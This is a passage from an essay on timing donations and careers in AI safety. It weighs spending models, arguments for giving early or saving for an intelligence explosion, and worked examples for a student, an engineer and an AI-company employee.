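| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

They estimated that funders were spending at most 3 per cent. Compared with spending a steady 4 per cent, the best schedule improved the model's result by 39 per cent if AI was due around 2030 and safety was of medium difficulty. If AI was due around 2050 and safety was hard, the improvement was less than 2 per cent.

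The model's estimate of effective altruists' wealth was soon out of date. The estimate was $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company went bankrupt 18 days after the model came out. In the model, halving the fund lowers the score, which is roughly the probability of success, from 0.32 to 0.22.

The main conclusion still holds after that loss. If 15 per cent of the remaining $15.3 billion was for AI risk, that left about $2.3 billion to spend on it. Spending 30 per cent of that a year would have come to about $690 million, whereas the three main funds gave about $80 million in 2023. Even the 5 per cent a year recommended for the slowest case would have come to $115 million.

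To apply the table today, a reader should count the years remaining and ignore the dates at the top. In 2022 the 2030 column described people who expected AI in about eight years, so in late 2026 it applies to people who expect it around 2034. Someone who expects AI in 2029 has less time than any case in the table, and would presumably spend more than 30 per cent a year.

These percentages are rough. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes thinking about some of them. It also leaves out safety research that other people pay for, which Cook and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness, and assumes that spending can't delay AI. Cook's follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (2022), estimates what a funder gains by correcting a mistaken belief about when AI will arrive. A funder who wrongly expected a medium wait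 gained 40 per cent by switching to the plan for a short one, while the opposite correction gained 20 per cent. On those estimates, spending too slowly is the worse mistake.

### Giving before other donors arrive

Cook and Corlouer's fund grows steadily from its own returns, but in practice much of the growth comes from new donors who arrive with a lot of money at once. Kaufman based his December 2025 argument for giving early on such an inflow from Anthropic's employees. In his example, other people give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give it all now or half in each year. The second $100,000 would raise the charity's budget by 9 per cent this year, but by only 1 per cent next year. Under logarithmic returns, it does nearly nine times as much good if the donor gives it now.

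Kaufman also argued that charities can't grow tenfold very quickly. Early money can pay for the managers and systems that a charity needs before it can use a much larger sum. He regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

Suppose a donor has $50,000 and expects AI safety funding to triple in two years. If returns are logarithmic, the field's work is worth k × ln(B), where B is its yearly budget and k reflects how much useful work there is to fund. One more dollar adds k/B, so when the budget triples, a dollar does a third as much good. Invested at 7 per cent a year, the $50,000 grows to $57,245 in those two years, but giving that sum then does only as much good as giving $19,100 today.

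| The field in two years | What the invested $50,000 is worth in today's donations | Yearly return needed to match giving now |
|---|---|---|
| Same budget | $57,200 | 0% |
| Twice the budget | $28,600 | 41% |
| Three times the budget | $19,100 | 73% |
| Three times the budget and twice as much useful work to fund | $38,200 | 22% |

The donor doesn't need to be sure that the money will arrive. If the budget will either triple or stay the same, giving now is better as long as the chance of tripling is above about 19 per cent. Anschell (2026) made a similar assumption about returns in *Preparing for a Flush Future*, suggesting that doubling a cause's funding might halve the cost-effectiveness of the next project.

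Some people who replied to Kaufman doubted that the money would come. One gave even odds that Anthropic would never sell shares to the public, and another said that few people under 40 give away millions after a windfall. Anthropic has since listed its shares at about five times the $300 billion valuation Kaufman had used, so he was right to expect a fortune. It is still unknown how much of it the staff will give away, or to what.

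Another reply was that large funders would see the inflow coming and spend more beforehand, until a dollar did about as much good in either year. That would remove the advantage of giving early. But Coefficient Giving is short of grantmakers, so it probably couldn't increase its early spending enough to do this.

The argument also depends on which charity the donor supports. One reply pointed out that Anthropic's wealth probably won't help a critic such as PauseAI. If PauseAI's budget is not going to triple, a donor can wait two years without new donors making the gift less useful.

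Some donations are useful only before a fixed date, and later donors can't make up for them. In October 2025, for example, Kaufman gave $14,000 to each of two candidates for Congress. Donations can't help a candidate win after the election, and a campaign for a new law may have only a few months before legislators vote. This is the strongest reason to give soon because it doesn't depend on forecasting how much others will give. But it applies mainly to political work, and a deadline alone doesn't justify funding a weak campaign.

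### Saving for the critical period

In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, July 2026), William MacAskill and Tom Davidson argued that rich donors should keep most of their money until the intelligence explosion has begun. They thought investments could plausibly grow between tenfold and a hundredfold, because share prices don't yet reflect how much AI could change the economy. Donors who waited would also know more about which problems matter, and could buy the labour of AI systems that replace human staff. MacAskill and Davidson did not think donors had to spend everything by the time human-level AI arrived.

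The replies to MacAskill mostly concern investment gains. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reported that a draft had suggested a large donor might give away 5 per cent of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N proposed 30 to 50 per cent, because other donors' money is also in AI companies. In the reply's example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year provides half of the year's funding. If the donor waits until that money has grown tenfold, everyone else's AI shares will have grown tenfold too, and the $10 billion will be about 1 per cent of annual funding of a trillion dollars.

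That example assumes $100 billion a year of new giving at today's share prices. This seems too high, because it would use up everything promised from Anthropic's shares, plus the OpenAI Foundation's entire stake, in less than five years. But even with a tenth as much new giving, the donor's share would fall from a half to about 9 per cent. Investment gains therefore help much less than they appear to, unless there is also more useful work to fund.

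Mowshowitz objected to the whole plan. In a passage a reader quoted to Carol N, he argued that the saved money would arrive either after humanity had lost or when things were going well and funding was abundant. Investing in AI might also speed up the danger. Carol N thought the disagreement came partly from different values. MacAskill believes that even if humanity survives, some futures would be far better than others, so money could still do good after the greatest danger of extinction had passed.

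One problem with waiting for better information, as Christiano pointed out in 2013, is that people learn mostly from experience and from work already under way, and very little from the passing of time. If every donor waits for evidence about which safety methods work, nobody pays for the experiments that would supply it. MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks that spending now in ways that help donors give faster and more effectively later will often look best, and he would also spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year on existing opportunities.

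The case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, as Forethought notes. Someone with $10 billion would have to fund worse and worse projects to spend it all this year, while someone with $50,000 can give it all to the best project they know of, so they gain less by spreading it over time. Small donors who wait also take the same risk as large ones that their investments will fall, as Anthropic's shares did soon after the listing.

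### If money can buy research

Money would do more if it could buy research from AI systems as well as from people. Suppose AI systems could do Alice's 80 units of work for $20,000 a year instead of $200,000. By Christiano's break-even formula, the engineer would then need to donate only $25,000 a year, instead of $250,000, to match the 100 units they could do themselves. For tasks like Alice's, almost any well-paid engineer would do better to donate.

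AI systems can't yet replace her so completely. OpenAI's agents still fail at about half of the research tasks that take a person a few hours, and much of safety research has no clear way to check the answer. If an agent reports that a model is honest, somebody has to decide whether the test could have detected a lie.

Even if AI labour were very cheap, the work that only people can do would still limit how many projects get finished. Suppose AI systems can do 60 per cent of the work on a project, and people must do the other 40 per cent, which includes choosing the question, checking the results and managing everyone involved. If the AI systems finish their share instantly and for free, the project still takes 40 per cent as long as before. The same people can then complete two and a half times as many projects, but a donor can't raise that number by buying more AI labour. Another person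 with good judgement becomes more valuable, while a beginner who can only run experiments becomes less valuable.

Political work may stay scarce for longer. An AI system can draft a bill in minutes, but officials still need time to meet the bill's supporters and decide whether to trust them. MacAskill worried that his own argument might fail for a similar reason. If philanthropists can learn to spend well only through a series of real-world trials, no amount of AI labour will let them catch up at the end.

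There may also be little time to buy AI labour once it is good enough. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, told Wiblin that a year or less might pass between AI automating AI research and the arrival of uncontrollably powerful systems. In that time, people would need to redirect enormous amounts of AI labour from making AI smarter to alignment research and defences against biological and cyber attacks. The companies that own the systems would make most of those decisions. They might keep their best models for their own use, and then even a donor with a large reserve could not buy access to them.

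A reserve could still be valuable. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the result improved by 36 per cent when the funder learned six months in advance that AI was coming and spent a tenth of the fund in that time. With a year's warning and a fifth of the fund spent, it improved by 56 per cent. The warning also made it better to spend faster beforehand. But the model's funder knows exactly when AI will arrive, while real people may disagree about whether the final year has begun.

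### A student, an engineer and an employee with shares

The best choice depends on a person's skills and money as well as the date. In the cases below, a short timeline leaves three years before AI systems do most research and a long one leaves 15. The figures for work and productivity are invented.

A student with two years left at university has little money to give, so the choice is mainly between working and learning. Suppose the student would be 30 per cent as productive as a trained researcher if they left now, and fully productive if they graduated first. If an intelligence explosion is three years away, leaving now produces the equivalent of 0.9 years of a trained researcher's work, and graduating first produces one year. If it is 15 years away, leaving produces 4.5 years and graduating produces 13. These figures assume that a student who leaves never improves. On the short timeline,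 a student should probably accept an offer from a team that would teach them as much as the university would. Few students will have such an offer, though, and leaving without one is unwise on either timeline, because a degree is hard to resume and the forecast may be wrong.

A student who expects 15 more years should also favour skills that may stay scarce, such as judgement, management and knowledge of government. Anschell, who helps run a university group, planned to tell students that there may be many more jobs by the time they graduate, and that people with experience will be able to fill the hardest posts.

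The mid-career engineer can donate $150,000 a year. Suppose the field's budget triples over two years and then stays level, so that this donation achieves as much as 60 of Alice's units of work in the first year, 35 in the second and 20 in each later year. As before, taking the safety post adds 20 units a year if Alice would otherwise fill it and 100 if it would stay empty.

| Time left | Donating | Working, if Alice would fill the post | Working, if the post would stay empty |
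|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 115 units | 60 units | 300 units |
| 15 years | 355 units | 300 units | 1,500 units |

On the short timeline, an engineer who is easy to replace should keep earning and give as early as possible, including any savings they can spare. On the long timeline, working and giving are nearly equal even for that engineer, and working becomes better if several years of experience would make them a manager or research leader. The table assumes that work keeps its value while donations lose theirs. If the new money also brings in many more engineers, each additional engineer will add less too.

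Kaufman faced a version of this choice when he left a large technology company in 2022. He now builds an early warning system for engineered pandemics. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Kaufman (2026) reports that his family's yearly giving fell from about $440,000 in the 2022 accounts to about $142,000 in 2025, even though they gave 81 per cent of their income and drew on savings to do it. He thought the move was worth the lost donations because many projects mainly lack dedicated people.

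He also argued that savings matter little if AI goes very badly or makes everyone rich. But he gave only a 55 per cent chance that the world would have changed substantially by 2028, so even by his estimate people may well still need ordinary savings then. He could take the risk because his family has rental income and would still have about $1 million after paying off the house, so an engineer without those reserves should keep more of their savings.

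An AI company employee with shares may have far more to give but be unable to sell yet. Most of Anthropic's staff cannot sell until spring 2027. On the short timeline, it may be worth paying to give sooner. If the field's budget triples steadily over two years, a gift made six months later is worth about 24 per cent less, so the employee could lose up to that share in interest or fees and still achieve at least as much as by waiting. Manifund's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* describes one method, in which an outside donor would give cash now in return for a financial interest in the employee's shares. As of April 2025, Anthropic had shown little interest in the idea.

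For the employee, giving sooner isn't worth losing the company's matching gift. With a three-for-one match, $1 million of shares provides $4 million, so giving without the match loses $3 million. Anthropic matches gifts only to 501(c)(3) charities, according to Anschell. An employee who wants to support lobbying groups or candidates can use their salary for that and keep the shares for charities.

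On the short timeline, the employee's work may matter more than the shares if the employee has a say in how the company uses its AI systems. Suppose the company spends $10 billion on computing during the critical year and the employee persuades it to move 0.1% of that to safety research. Safety research would gain $10 million of computing, which outsiders might be unable to buy at any price. Most employees have no such influence and should give sooner.

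With 15 years left, the employee has time to sell the shares gradually and reinvest the money in assets that don't depend on AI. AI shares will probably be worth most when other donors are also richest, and least when charities need help. The employee could also leave to become a grantmaker or start an organisation, since they no longer need a salary. If they made small grants from the first year, they would learn which of their judgements were wrong before giving away most of the money.
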